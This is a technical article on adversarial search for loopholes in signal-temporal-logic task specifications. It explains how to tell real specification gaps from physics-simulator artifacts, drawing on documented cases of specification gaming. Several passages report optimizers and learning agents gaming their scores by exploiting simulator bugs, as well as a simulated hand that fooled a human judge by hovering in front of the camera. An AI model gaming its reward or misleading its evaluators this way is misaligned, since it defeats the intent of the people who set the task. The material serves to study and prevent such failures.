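# Telling simulator defects from specification defects in adversarial testing of formal task specifications

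## Formal task specifications, adversarial search and simulators

A formal task specification states, in a logic or in program code, what a system must achieve, precisely enough for a machine to check it against the record of a run. Engineers use such specifications to test circuits, cars and robots, and sometimes as the training goal for a learning system. The check is exact, but it covers only what the engineers wrote down, which is usually less than they intended, so a system can satisfy the specification without doing what they wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases of this. In one of them, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the block.

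Engineers can look for such omissions before anyone relies on the specification. In an adversarial search, an optimizer or a learning agent searches for behavior that satisfies the specification but violates its intent. This takes many runs, some of them violent, so engineers normally use a simulator. Because the simulator has errors of its own, the search can return behavior that is impossible on a real robot and miss behavior that a real robot could produce.

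### A can, a shelf and a formula

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a can from the floor and put it on a shelf. The engineers specify only that at some moment the can's height reaches 0.9 m and stays there for 2 seconds. They write this in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced. An STL formula starts from comparisons between a measured number and a constant, here h ≥ 0.9, where h is the height of the can's base in metres. It joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators for time. The can needs two of those: F≤a, "at some moment within the next a seconds", and G≤b, "at every moment of the next b seconds". For a run of 30 seconds the whole specification is

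F≤28 G≤2 (h ≥ 0.9)

Specifications of this form are common. The opening example in Maler and Ničković's later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, requires a signal to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. A settled signal is more or less what the circuit designer wants, whereas the can's height is a proxy for something that does not appear in the formula.

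A true-or-false verdict gives a search little guidance, because nearly all early attempts fail and the verdict doesn't show which came closer to succeeding. Search tools therefore use a robustness value, a number that is positive when a trace (the recorded sequence of states of one run) satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and larger in magnitude the wider the margin. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines the underlying idea geometrically. The robustness of a signal that satisfies a formula is its distance from the set of signals that do not. Any signal closer to it than this distance also satisfies the formula.

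Tools do not measure that distance directly. They work up through the formula and arrive at a number that, as Fainekos and Pappas prove, never overstates it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules. The comparison h ≥ 0.9 scores h − 0.9. "Not" flips the sign and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" takes the lowest score in its time window and "eventually" the highest. For the can this gives

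ρ = max over t from 0 to 28 of [ min over t′ from t to t + 2 of ( h(t′) − 0.9 ) ]

Every 2-second window of the run has a lowest height for the can. The score is the highest of these values minus 0.9. If the shelf board is at 0.95 m, a can standing on it scores about +0.05, and a can that never leaves the floor scores −0.9.

A learning agent can use the same number as its reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposed this as a way to avoid badly designed rewards. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each mess it clears and so learns to make messes first. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) made a similar argument in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* and tested the approach on a simulated pick-and-place arm. A formula is arguably easier to read and discuss than a hand-tuned sum of reward terms,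 but the rules above score only the requirements it includes.

### One time step of a physics engine

The heights that go into the formula come from a physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion, collisions and contact forces. It advances in small time steps, and *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes the pipeline that most robot simulators share. Collision detection finds the pairs of bodies that touch or nearly touch, along with the contact points, the direction of contact and the gap between the surfaces (negative if they overlap). Contact resolution computes the pushes and friction forces at those points. Time integration then moves every body forward. For the last part most frameworks use the scheme that Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, write out, with position q, velocity v, acceleration a and step length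 Δt:

v_new = v + a · Δt

q_new = q + v_new · Δt

The acceleration follows from Newton's laws once all the forces are known, but the contact forces are hard to compute. Real contact comes from repulsion between atoms and from microscopic roughness, which no one can simulate at the scale of a robot. So engines, as Beker and colleagues put it, reproduce what contacts do without reproducing how they do it. MuJoCo, an engine widely used in robotics research, lets bodies sink into each other slightly, and its *Computation* chapter presents these soft contacts and the rival hard contacts as two different approximations to reality. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), how far a loaded contact sinks in is a number that somebody chose. The same survey cites an early comparison in which engines running beyond their stable step length were in effect simulating a different physics,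 where a hand could no longer hold its object. Collision detection can also introduce errors. Beker and colleagues mention a benchmark of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which was right in every test case.

The second line of the scheme shows how a can might take off, because a body changes position within a step only through its velocity. If a step begins with a gripper finger 4.4 cm deep inside the can, and the engine clears the whole overlap in that one step of 2 milliseconds, the can needs a velocity of 0.044 / 0.002 = 22 m/s. It keeps that velocity into the next step unless something stops it. Engines have settings that soften such corrections, but a search can look for situations where those settings are not enough.

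### Three ways to satisfy the can specification

Suppose a search looks for runs that score well but leave the shelf empty. It might return a run in which the arm lifts the can to 1.10 m and keeps holding it there. This run scores +0.20, which is better than the score for putting the can on the shelf. A real arm could do the same. The specification has a gap (also called a loophole) because it doesn't require the can to be on the shelf or the arm to let go of it.

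Or the gripper might press the can against the floor at an odd angle until an error in the contact calculation throws the can upward at 22 m/s, a speed seen in an actual simulator run. Without air resistance, the can's height after t seconds is 22t − ½ · 9.81 · t². It stays above 0.9 m from 0.04 to 4.44 seconds after launch, or about 4.4 seconds, which is more than twice the 2 seconds the formula requires. The can peaks near 24.7 m. The best 2-second window is centred on the peak and its lowest point is at about 19.8 m, so the score is about +18.9. No real gripper of this kind throws a can that high by pinching it. The finding is a simulator artifact because it depends on a simulator defect, a fault or simplification that makes the simulator behave unlike the real system.

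The last case occurs on the real robot, where a camera reads the can's height from a marker on its side. The marker has come off and stuck to the gripper. When the gripper rises to 1.10 m, the reading rises with it and the formula scores +0.20, though the can is still on the floor. The simulator has no marker, since the program that evaluates the formula takes the true height directly from the engine. The search cannot find this failure, however long it runs. This is a missed loophole, a gap that a system can exploit in reality but that cannot appear in the simulator.

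Doing the job scores +0.05, holding the can in the air scores +0.20, and the impossible throw scores +18.9, nearly four hundred times as much as doing the job. An optimizer that only maximizes robustness will choose the throw if it can find it. Robustness is useful as a guide because it measures a margin, but a large physics error can inflate that margin.

Krakovna and colleagues describe examples similar to all three cases. The flipped Lego block exploits a gap in the specification. A simulated robot meant to learn to walk exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the person judging the pictures believed it had succeeded. This resembles the marker case, except that the simulator did show the problem, because the picture was part of the simulation. A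 simulator can reproduce a fooled measurement as long as the measurement itself is modelled.

### The sets behind the findings

Four sets of traces make the distinctions exact. Let S contain the traces that the simulator can produce, R those that reality can produce, Φ those that satisfy the specification, and I those that meet the intent. A trace has to record both the true height of the can and the height that the formula receives. Otherwise the run with the loose marker would look just like the run with the can held in the air. Whether a trace belongs to Φ depends on the received height, while whether it belongs to I depends on where the can really ends up. In the simulator the two heights are always equal, so S contains no trace in which they differ.

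The trouble is all in Φ outside I, the traces that satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose. What kind of trouble a trace is depends on S and R:

| In S (simulator can produce it) | In R (reality can produce it) | Kind | Can example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | specification gap, visible to the search | arm holds the can in the air |
| yes | no | simulator artifact | can flies up at 22 m/s |
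| no | yes | missed loophole | marker sticks to the gripper |

Traces in neither S nor R can be ignored. The opposite error is a specification that is too strict, which leaves some traces in I outside Φ. An example is a run in which the arm sets the can down properly with one second left on the clock. An adversarial search does not look for this error.

The person running the search knows that a finding is in S, because the simulator produced it, and in Φ, because the formula scored it. Deciding whether it is in I takes a judgment about intent, which is easy for a can and may be hard for something subtler. Deciding whether it is in R takes evidence from outside the search.

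R also needs a tolerance. No physical run matches a simulated one exactly, so "reality can produce it" has to mean that reality can produce something close. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) offers a sensible measure of closeness. If the real arm makes the same lift as the simulated one but 0.3 seconds later, a moment-by-moment comparison shows a large error during the lift. The Skorokhod metric allows the time axis to be stretched and squeezed, as long as events keep their order. Each such adjustment is scored by its biggest shift in time or its biggest remaining mismatch in value, whichever is larger, and the distance is the lowest score possible.

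With a tolerance in place, the guarantee from Fainekos and Pappas becomes useful. The run that holds the can at 1.10 m scores +0.20, so a real run whose height stays less than 0.20 m from it at every moment also satisfies the formula. The thrown can has a margin of 18.9 m, but that doesn't protect against the simulator's error here, because the real can stays near the floor, more than 24 m below the simulated peak, and the guarantee only covers errors smaller than the margin.

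S is not fixed either, since changing the solver or the step length produces, strictly speaking, a different S. Deshmukh and colleagues compared models that differed only in the numerical method for solving their equations, and the traces differed enough to violate a requirement on settling time.

Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so they also classify the sliding walker as a case of misspecification, because its designers made wrong assumptions about the simulated physics. This broader usage is reasonable, since a wrong assumption about the world can harm a deployed system just as a wrong formula can. The narrower usage is more useful for repairs because it separates gaps, which require changing the formula, from artifacts, which require changing the simulator.

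### Adversarial search and falsification

Much of what researchers have measured about findings made in simulation comes from a related task, falsification. A survey of safety validation by Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) describes it as finding disturbances in the environment that make a system fail. The controller stays fixed. In the can example, engineers would keep the arm's program unchanged, vary the can's weight, its starting position and the friction of the gripper pads, and look for a run in which the can slips and ρ falls below zero.

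Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through a standard benchmark in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the peak speed in that time. Each input consists of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, and interpolation fills in the values between them. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards is a near miss, with a peak of 119.6 and a robustness of about +0.4. Full throttle throughout is a counterexample, with a peak of 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2.

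Falsification and adversarial search can use the same simulator and scoring, but a falsifier lowers the score by choosing what happens to a controller, while an adversarial search chooses the behavior itself and keeps the score above zero. A negative score is enough for falsification to succeed, at least within the simulator. In adversarial search, the score must be positive and the behavior must also be wrong, since most ways of satisfying a decent specification are good. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs with machine-checked proofs, reproduces twenty attacks on one program specification, each an attempt to satisfy the contract while doing something wrong. One of the candidates that passed the verifier, for example, also passed the hidden tests and was another correct solution.

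The best direct measurements of adversarial search come from programs too. In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) took 12 programming tasks with machine-checkable contracts, deleted one requirement from each contract, and asked language models for wrong programs that would still pass. A program counted only if it compiled and ran, passed the weakened contract, failed the original one, and gave a wrong answer on at least one official test case. With three independent attempts per episode, the models succeeded in 85 of 144 episodes (59.0%). When each new attempt came with compiler, verifier and test results for the previous one, they succeeded in 39 (27.1%). The kind of feedback that helps a model write correct programs made the models less successful at finding wrong ones that met these criteria, although the effect did not reappear in two other verification languages,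 Dafny and Lean.

These results show that a search can find gaps in formal specifications at a good rate, but the tests had two advantages that someone testing a robot lacks. First, Agrawal knew the full intent, having created each gap by deleting a known requirement. Second, a program's real environment is a computer, so S and R are practically the same and simulator artifacts are hardly a concern.

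The evidence on that question comes from falsification. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) searched a simulator for dangerous encounters between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, then staged a selection of them on a test track with the real car and a dummy. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the safe cases were also safe. These figures are relevant to adversarial search because both methods use findings from S to draw conclusions about R, but the rates may be different for adversarial search. A falsifier works through a controller designed to behave sensibly, so most runs stay close to ordinary driving or grasping. An adversarial search can choose any motion, including ones no engineer had in mind when tuning the contact settings, so a larger share of its findings is probably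 artifacts.

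## Simulator defects that searches have exploited

The can that flew off at 22 m/s was a worked example, but optimizers have produced many real cases like it. The best-known ones come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidates, keep the best and copy them with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about such algorithms from the researchers involved, and several of the stories depend on a fault in a simulator.

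The searches in these examples were meant to design something, such as a creature that swims or a brake that stops an aircraft, not to test a specification. They scored candidates by speed or force instead of an STL formula. But like an adversarial search, they raised the score through any motion the physics engine allowed. An adversarial search is probably even more likely to exploit a defect, because it discards the candidates that do the job properly.

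### Energy from the integrator

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, selecting their bodies and controllers for swimming, walking or jumping. His simulator first used the explicit Euler method, the simplest way to step equations of motion forward in time. According to Lehman and colleagues, the method worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up in fast motion. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

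A short calculation shows where the energy comes from. Treat the twitching part as a mass on a spring, with position x, velocity v and acceleration −w²x, where w is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. With a time step h, explicit Euler computes both new values from the old ones:

x_new = x + h · v

v_new = v − h · w² · x

The energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + w²x²), and in reality it stays constant. After one step it is

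E_new = ½[(v − h·w²·x)² + w²·(x + h·v)²]

Multiplying out gives a term −2h·w²·x·v from the first bracket and +2h·w²·x·v from the second. These cancel, leaving

E_new = (1 + w²h²) · E

So every step adds energy, wherever the part is in its swing. With w = 10 rad/s (about 1.6 swings per second) and h = 0.01 s, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, or 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7-fold over the 100 steps in one second. At w = 1 it grows 1% in a second, which is too little to notice. At w = 50, or eight swings per second, the factor per step is 1.25, and the energy would grow almost 5 billion-fold in a second. The growth over one second is roughly e^(w²h), so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent, while halving the time step only halves it.

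Drag from the water removes energy. If drag slows the part at a rate of c times its velocity, the same algebra shows that the swing dies down when c is larger than w²h and grows when c is smaller. For c = 1 per second and h = 0.01 s, the crossover is at w = 10. Slow paddling therefore behaves much as it would in real water, and only fast twitching gains energy from the simulator's error. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a limb driven by simulated muscles isn't a free spring, but they do explain why the creatures twitched.

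Sims patched the exploit, and his later simulator used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, a more accurate integrator that adjusts its step size according to its estimated error. There is no record of how he first noticed the exploit, but he probably saw it while watching the creatures, since *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions a reel of "bloopers" showing unexpected ways of cheating. The creatures existed only in simulation, so he could not test the twitch on hardware.

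Most robot simulators today compute the new position from the new velocity, and this change alone stops the oscillator's energy from drifting. With w = 10 and h = 0.01, the energy varies by about 5% but keeps returning to its starting value. The twitch would gain little under this scheme, at least until w·h reaches 2, where this scheme diverges too.

Even a better physics engine can still fail when joints are stiff and commands are violent. In 1999 and 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial engine with a long time step of 0.05 s (*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*). They tried to limit the joint forces, but some creatures still evolved movements that the engine could not resolve at that step. The solver then failed to converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey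 handled this by aborting any creature that exceeded a threshold for engine warnings or velocity, without repairing the engine itself. They also tried other engines, and concluded that all had some such weakness and that evolution would almost inevitably find it.

### Contact found too late

A physics engine that checks for contact only at the end of each time step may find a body already inside the floor. Engines commonly push the body out with a spring-like force proportional to its depth. Compressing a real spring takes work, but this body met no resistance on its way in, so the simulation has added energy to the system.

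With a time step of 0.01 s, a 1 kg body that reaches the floor at 2 m/s can sink 2 cm before the engine registers the contact. If the engine models the contact as a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, the spring then holds ½ · 100,000 · 0.02² = 20 J, although the body arrived with only ½ · 1 · 2² = 2 J. A spring that resisted from first touch would have stopped the body after 6.3 mm and stored exactly 2 J.

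For a body of mass m, a contact of stiffness k and a sink of one full step, the ratio of stored to arriving energy is

½·k·(v·h)² / (½·m·v²) = k·h²/m

The speed cancels out. Here the ratio is 10, and a step one tenth as long would bring it down to 0.1.

The body can leave with even more energy, because the engine applies the force for a whole step. At a depth of 2 cm the force is 2,000 N, which changes the velocity of a 1 kg body by 20 m/s in 0.01 s. The body leaves the floor at 18 m/s with 162 J, enough to rise 16.5 m. If the body instead touches the floor only a millisecond before the step ends, it is 2 mm deep, the force is 200 N, and the next step brings it to a stop. The two outcomes are separated by a few milliseconds in the time of contact, which a search can tune.

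Nick Cheney's soft robots exploited this kind of delay. Each consisted of small cubes, some of which swelled and shrank like muscle, and evolution selected for distance travelled. To save computing time, the simulator set its step length h by a rule of thumb that treated robots with more cubes as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cubes, which gave a long step. The lowest cubes then sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them out, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. To fix this, the team increased the damping at ground contacts, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the step calculation so that the cubes sank in less. The damping removes the spurious energy after it appears, and the other two changes reduce how much appears.

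The original publication, *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013), describes the simulator, the evolved bodies and half a dozen common gaits, but not the time-step exploit. One of the gaits, called Jitter, moves a robot forward by bouncing its back section up and down. Nothing suggests that Jitter depends on the defect, but a reader could not tell from the description, because a vibration caused by the defect could be described in much the same way. The team archived every evolved robot along with the source code, so it should be possible to check. The paper also shows an evolved soft robot from earlier work that was built and made to move in a pressure chamber, but nobody seems to have built one of the vibrating robots.

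### Contact found where there is none

The can example comes from *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examines benchmarks for robot control models. In one task, a simulated robot places a 10-gram can in a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can gains 2.4 J and flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure. The jump happens between two camera frames, so a video shows the can flying but not the cause of the launch. The team found the cause by recording the state of every body at every physics step.

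The engine, PhysX, had reported an overlap that did not exist. Its distance calculation treats a triangle as degenerate (too small to use) when the squared cross product of two of its edges is at most 2⁻²³. With lengths in metres, that applies to any triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², and the basket's thin wall contains pieces that small. Zhou and colleagues traced 35 episodes in which the engine reported contact between pieces that were typically 15 mm apart, with a typical false overlap of 21.5 mm. Removing that overlap in one step requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, fairly close to the 4.4 m/s by which the can's velocity usually changed.

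Before choosing a repair, they placed the can in its basket in 300 positions, without a robot, and changed one setting at a time. With the benchmark's settings, the engine threw the can in 91% of positions, typically at 8.8 m/s. Making the can ten times heavier had almost no effect on how often this happened. More solver iterations made the throws faster (16.8 m/s), presumably because the solver corrected the false overlap more thoroughly. Only capping the speed at which the engine separates bodies helped, and a cap of 0.1 m/s stopped every throw. But a cap that stays on for a whole run also interferes with real contacts, and on one task it cut a model's success rate from 90% to 50%. The better repair was to use the much smaller threshold from a newer PhysX version, which reduced the number of scripted demonstrations containing such an event from 18 to 1 in the can task.

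No search had exploited this defect. The control models were trying to put the can in the basket, and the throw usually made them fail. But a search that scores height would get +18.9 from the same throw. The team compared the models' overall scores with results on a real robot but did not try to reproduce the throw. They hardly needed to, since nothing touching the can could have given it 2.4 J.

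The same audit found an error that would be harder to recognize. In another benchmark, objects sometimes stuck to an open gripper and moved with it. An automatic rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The team checked 20 clips by eye, and in 10 of them the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. In the can example, this error would let the arm hold the can at 1.10 m with its fingers open. The score would be +0.20, the same as for the run that reveals a real gap in the specification, and the height signal would look normal.

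### Collisions with the wrong response

Sims's creatures also exploited an error in the simulator's collision code. When he selected for jumping, some creatures triggered the error by knocking corners of two of their own body parts together, which sent them into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers", in the words of Lehman and colleagues. When two parts of one body collide, the forces on them are equal and opposite, so the collision alone cannot lift the body's centre of mass. To jump, a creature has to push against the ground. Lehman and colleagues don't specify whether the faulty code made these forces unequal or added energy that the legs then used to push against the ground. After Sims fixed the code, later creatures jumped in physically possible ways.

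A second case comes from NERO, a video game in which players train teams of simulated robots that evolve while the game runs. Players put walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them up the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the game engine, Torque, and after they fixed it the robots walked around the walls. A game has no physical counterpart, so the wiggle can be called an artifact only by comparison with the world the designers meant to build.

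The wiggle evolved consistently. Separate runs in the same simulator share its bugs, so their arriving at the same behavior shows only that the behavior is easy to find in that simulator. A large defect would be expected to produce the same agreement.

### A force that overflowed to zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to write control software for the equipment that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable wound on two drums, and the software sets the braking pressure on the drums. A good program stops the aircraft quickly without straining the cable, the airframe or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but the algorithm almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, even for heavy bombers.

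He was suspicious, so he looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and turned to the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does after 65,535. The scoring program then scored the most violent possible stop as one with no strain. For any requirement of the form "the force always stays below a limit", zero gives the highest possible robustness value, so a formal specification would have given the same wrong result. Lehman and colleagues call the error a floating-point overflow, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic overflows to infinity, so a conversion to whole numbers may have been involved. The difference matters because a check for infinite values would not catch a zero.

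The account does not describe how Feldt corrected the force calculation or any test on a real brake. Feldt (1999) turned the surprise into a method in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, which proposed evolving programs early in a project to learn what different requirements would lead to. This is similar to searching a specification for gaps.

The speed of the search's progress revealed this defect. Another story from the collection describes a defect revealed by unusually slow progress. Researchers were evolving controllers for a robot arm in a newly modified simulator, and evolution took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they saw it swing its elbow away from the target and whip it back, turning the whole robot by inertia. The change to the simulator had disabled the main motor.

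### Jittering feet on a real robot

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, ran an exploit on a physical machine, which nobody did in the cases so far. They built a four-legged robot with eight motors, modelled on a popular simulated benchmark, and a MuJoCo simulation of it. The reward was simply progress in a given direction. In early experiments, some policies earned a high reward by rapidly switching the joint commands between extremes. This made the simulated robot's feet jitter and slid it forward, but the same leg motions did not move the real robot forward.

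Lupu and colleagues repaired the contact model by adjusting solref and solimp, two groups of MuJoCo settings that control how soft and how damped contacts are. They sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors, watched whether the robot slid along the floor, and changed the settings until the sliding stopped. They had also measured the floor's friction with a tilted plate and the motors' stiffness with a kitchen scale, but neither measurement determines how soft or damped a simulated contact should be. The sliding test is easy to run and requires no learning, but it covers only the exploit they already knew about.

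They also gave the simulated motors a lag with a time constant of 0.12 s, because the joints reacted too aggressively to small errors. If this is an ordinary first-order lag, it also makes jittering harder. A command that oscillates at ten cycles per second would be reduced to about 13% of its amplitude, while a stride of one cycle per second would keep about 80%.

With the revised simulation they trained 2,304 policies, selected ten with speeds from 13 to 23 cm/s, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, so the gross exploit was gone. But the policy that ranked first in simulation came sixth on the robot. The experiment does not show why. Some of the top policy's lead may have come from smaller errors in the simulation, but part of the change in ranking may also be due to chance or to the cable that some policies got tangled in.

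According to *ConCent* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation often exploits unrealistic contacts, producing policies that fail on the real robot. To prevent this, its method adjusts the shape of the simulated contact surfaces until the simulator reproduces a real demonstration, then restricts learning to the sequence of contacts in that demonstration. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that neural-network simulators are open to the same kind of exploitation.

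### How common artifacts are

It is hard to estimate from these cases how often searches exploit simulator defects. Lehman and colleagues invited stories through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. This method favors striking exploits, such as a creature that jumps like a grasshopper. It would miss a creature that swims 5% faster because of a rounding error, which probably nobody would notice. Research papers also usually describe the final, successful experiment and leave out the exploits that came before it. Cheney's paper does this, and the Open Ant team describe the experiments with the jittering policies as unreported.

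A count would also depend on who sorts the cases. The collection classifies Sims's creatures that fell over instead of walking as a case of badly specified goals. It classifies a model of carbon in which all the atoms ended up at one point the same way, but it counts the endless points that an algorithm scored in the Atari game Q\*bert as a bug.

Counts of how many of an adversarial search's findings are simulator artifacts are hard to find and may not exist. The closest is an audit by Zhou and colleagues of failures by robot control models. On five tasks that involve putting things into thin-walled containers, 40 of one model's 44 failures contained an event in which an object shot off without a physical cause. On the benchmark's other 45 tasks, 12 of the model's 146 failures contained such an event. For a second model, the figures were 6 of 10 failures on the container tasks and none of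 38 on six other tasks. The detector that flagged these events was fairly reliable on the can task, where engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips to be physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of its flags were correct.

The share ranges from zero to about 90% depending on what the robot has to touch, so an average over all tasks would be a poor guide to any one of them. The share also seems to depend on the physics engine. In two benchmarks that run on MuJoCo, the audit found such events in only 2 of 400 and 5 of 300 episodes, and none of the objects moved faster than 1.6 m/s.

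An adversarial search can find even the defects that rarely appear in random motions. If a defect appeared in one of every 100,000 random motions, a benchmark with 2,060 episodes, like the main one in the audit, would have about a 2% chance of containing it. Each experiment in the soft-robot study had 35 runs of 30 robots over 1,000 generations, or about a million candidates. A search of that size would encounter the defect about ten times by chance, and once would be enough for the optimizer if the defect scored as well as the thrown can.

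## Setting up the search to produce fewer artifacts

A search keeps whatever scores highest, so it favors small simulator errors as well as large ones, such as the one that threw the can.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose 1,000 runs of the arm all lift the can to 0.85 m. That is 5 cm too low, so every run should score −0.05. The simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each height, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. Nearly all the runs still fail, but the largest of the 1,000 errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, or 6.5 cm, so the best run seems to reach 0.915 m and satisfy the formula. Among a million runs, the largest error averages about 4.9 standard deviations, or 9.7 cm.

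Here, searching a thousand times more increases the winner's error by only 50%. Physics engines are probably worse, because their contact errors are tiny in most steps but occasionally enormous, so the largest error grows much faster as the search gets longer.

In a real search the runs also differ in merit, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If merit and error are independent and both normally distributed, the share of the lead that comes from error is, on average,

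error variance / (merit variance + error variance)

If the errors and the merits have equal spreads, half of the lead is error. If the errors spread three times as widely as the merits, 90% of the lead is error. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, point out that engineers can usually sense what their simulation tools get wrong and avoid relying on it, but nothing makes an optimizer avoid it.

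One easy precaution is to cap the score. If the search counts every score above +0.05 as +0.05, throwing the can no longer scores higher than holding it in the air, though the search may still return the throw. The drawback is that the search also stops favoring wide margins, and a finding with a wide margin is more likely to survive small differences between the simulator and the real arm.

### Simulation optimization bias

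Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give this effect an exact form for searches that use many versions of a simulator. Let ξ stand for a simulator's settings, such as masses and friction, drawn at random from some distribution. A candidate θ scores J(θ, ξ) in that simulator. Let J(θ) be its average over the whole distribution and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n sampled simulators. The search sees only Ĵₙ. The simulation optimization bias is

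b = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ)

and it is never negative. To see why, take the candidate whose true average is best. In every sample, the winning score is at least as high as this candidate's score. Averaging over all possible samples turns this candidate's score into its true average, which is the second term, so the first term cannot be smaller. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies because a maximum is a convex function.)

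Suppose half of all simulated cans are slippery and half are rough. Grip A scores 1 on slippery cans and 0 on rough ones, and grip B does the opposite, so each has a true average of 0.5. If the search samples only one can, it always finds a grip that scores 1. With two cans the expected best score is 0.75, and with 100 it is about 0.54. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected best score never rises as the number of simulators grows.

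Sampling more simulators reduces only the errors that vary between them. Suppose every simulator in the family adds the same false bonus e(θ) to candidate θ. The search then maximizes J(θ) + e(θ) however many simulators it uses. The measured bias goes to zero, but the search still picks candidates with a large bonus. The false overlap that threw the can is largely an error of this kind. A tenfold change in the can's mass hardly affected how often the engine threw it, so the throw would occur in nearly every simulator in a family that varied the can's mass.

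More accurate physics would reduce artifacts, but Mouret and colleagues note that detailed simulators are slow, sometimes slower than the real process, and never exact. The other options change the search itself, and nearly all the measurements of how well they work come from searches for useful controllers rather than adversarial searches.

### What the search controls

The search for a bad way of lifting the can could set as few as three numbers: where to grip, how fast to lift and how high. At the other extreme, it could send every motor a new command 50 times a second. For a seven-joint arm and a 30-second run, that makes 10,500 numbers, enough to make the gripper tremble or hammer the can against the floor. A middle option is to choose ten positions for each joint, 70 numbers in all, and have a conventional controller move the arm smoothly between them.

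Scheper and de Croon (2017), in *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, used simulated evolution to study this kind of abstraction in a swarm of small flying robots that had to form a triangle. The evolved controller gives high-level commands, and a feedback loop on each robot carries them out. The loop can correct some of the difference between simulated and real motors, and it filters out most commands that no sensible controller would give.

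A search over only a few parameters can still produce artifacts. Mouret and colleagues optimized the gait of a four-legged robot with eight motors, using only two parameters. Every joint followed a sine wave of fixed frequency and could turn at most 75 degrees either way from its centre. One parameter set the robot's posture and the other set the size of the swing. The best gaits from ten optimization runs averaged 1,294 mm in 10 seconds in simulation, but only 411 mm on the real robot. The standard deviation on the robot was 425 mm, larger than the mean, so some gaits must have worked far better than others.

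With only two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could map the whole search space, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The real trials took 10 seconds each, or about 15 hours of walking in total. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have one important peak. In one corner, the simulator predicted long distances but the robot barely moved. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot. They attributed most of the gap to foot slippage, which the contact model could not reproduce finely enough, and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow.

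Narrowing the controls also removes genuine loopholes from the search. Suppose the arm can jam the can against the front edge of the shelf, 0.92 m above the floor, and leave it hanging there. This satisfies the formula with a score of +0.02 and is a real gap in the specification. A search that sets only a grip, a speed and a height may never try it. *ConCent*, the 2026 method that restricts learning to the sequence of contacts in a real demonstration, would exclude it by design if the demonstration showed the can landing on the shelf. That restriction is sensible for training a robot, but when testing a specification it removes most of the behavior that the search is supposed to explore.

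### Actuator limits

Limits on motor speed, torque and response time rule out fewer real loopholes, because a loophole that needs an impossible motor is not a real one. Simulated motors often respond instantly to commands. Adding a lag, as Lupu and colleagues did, would damp rapid commands and make jittering feet harder to exploit.

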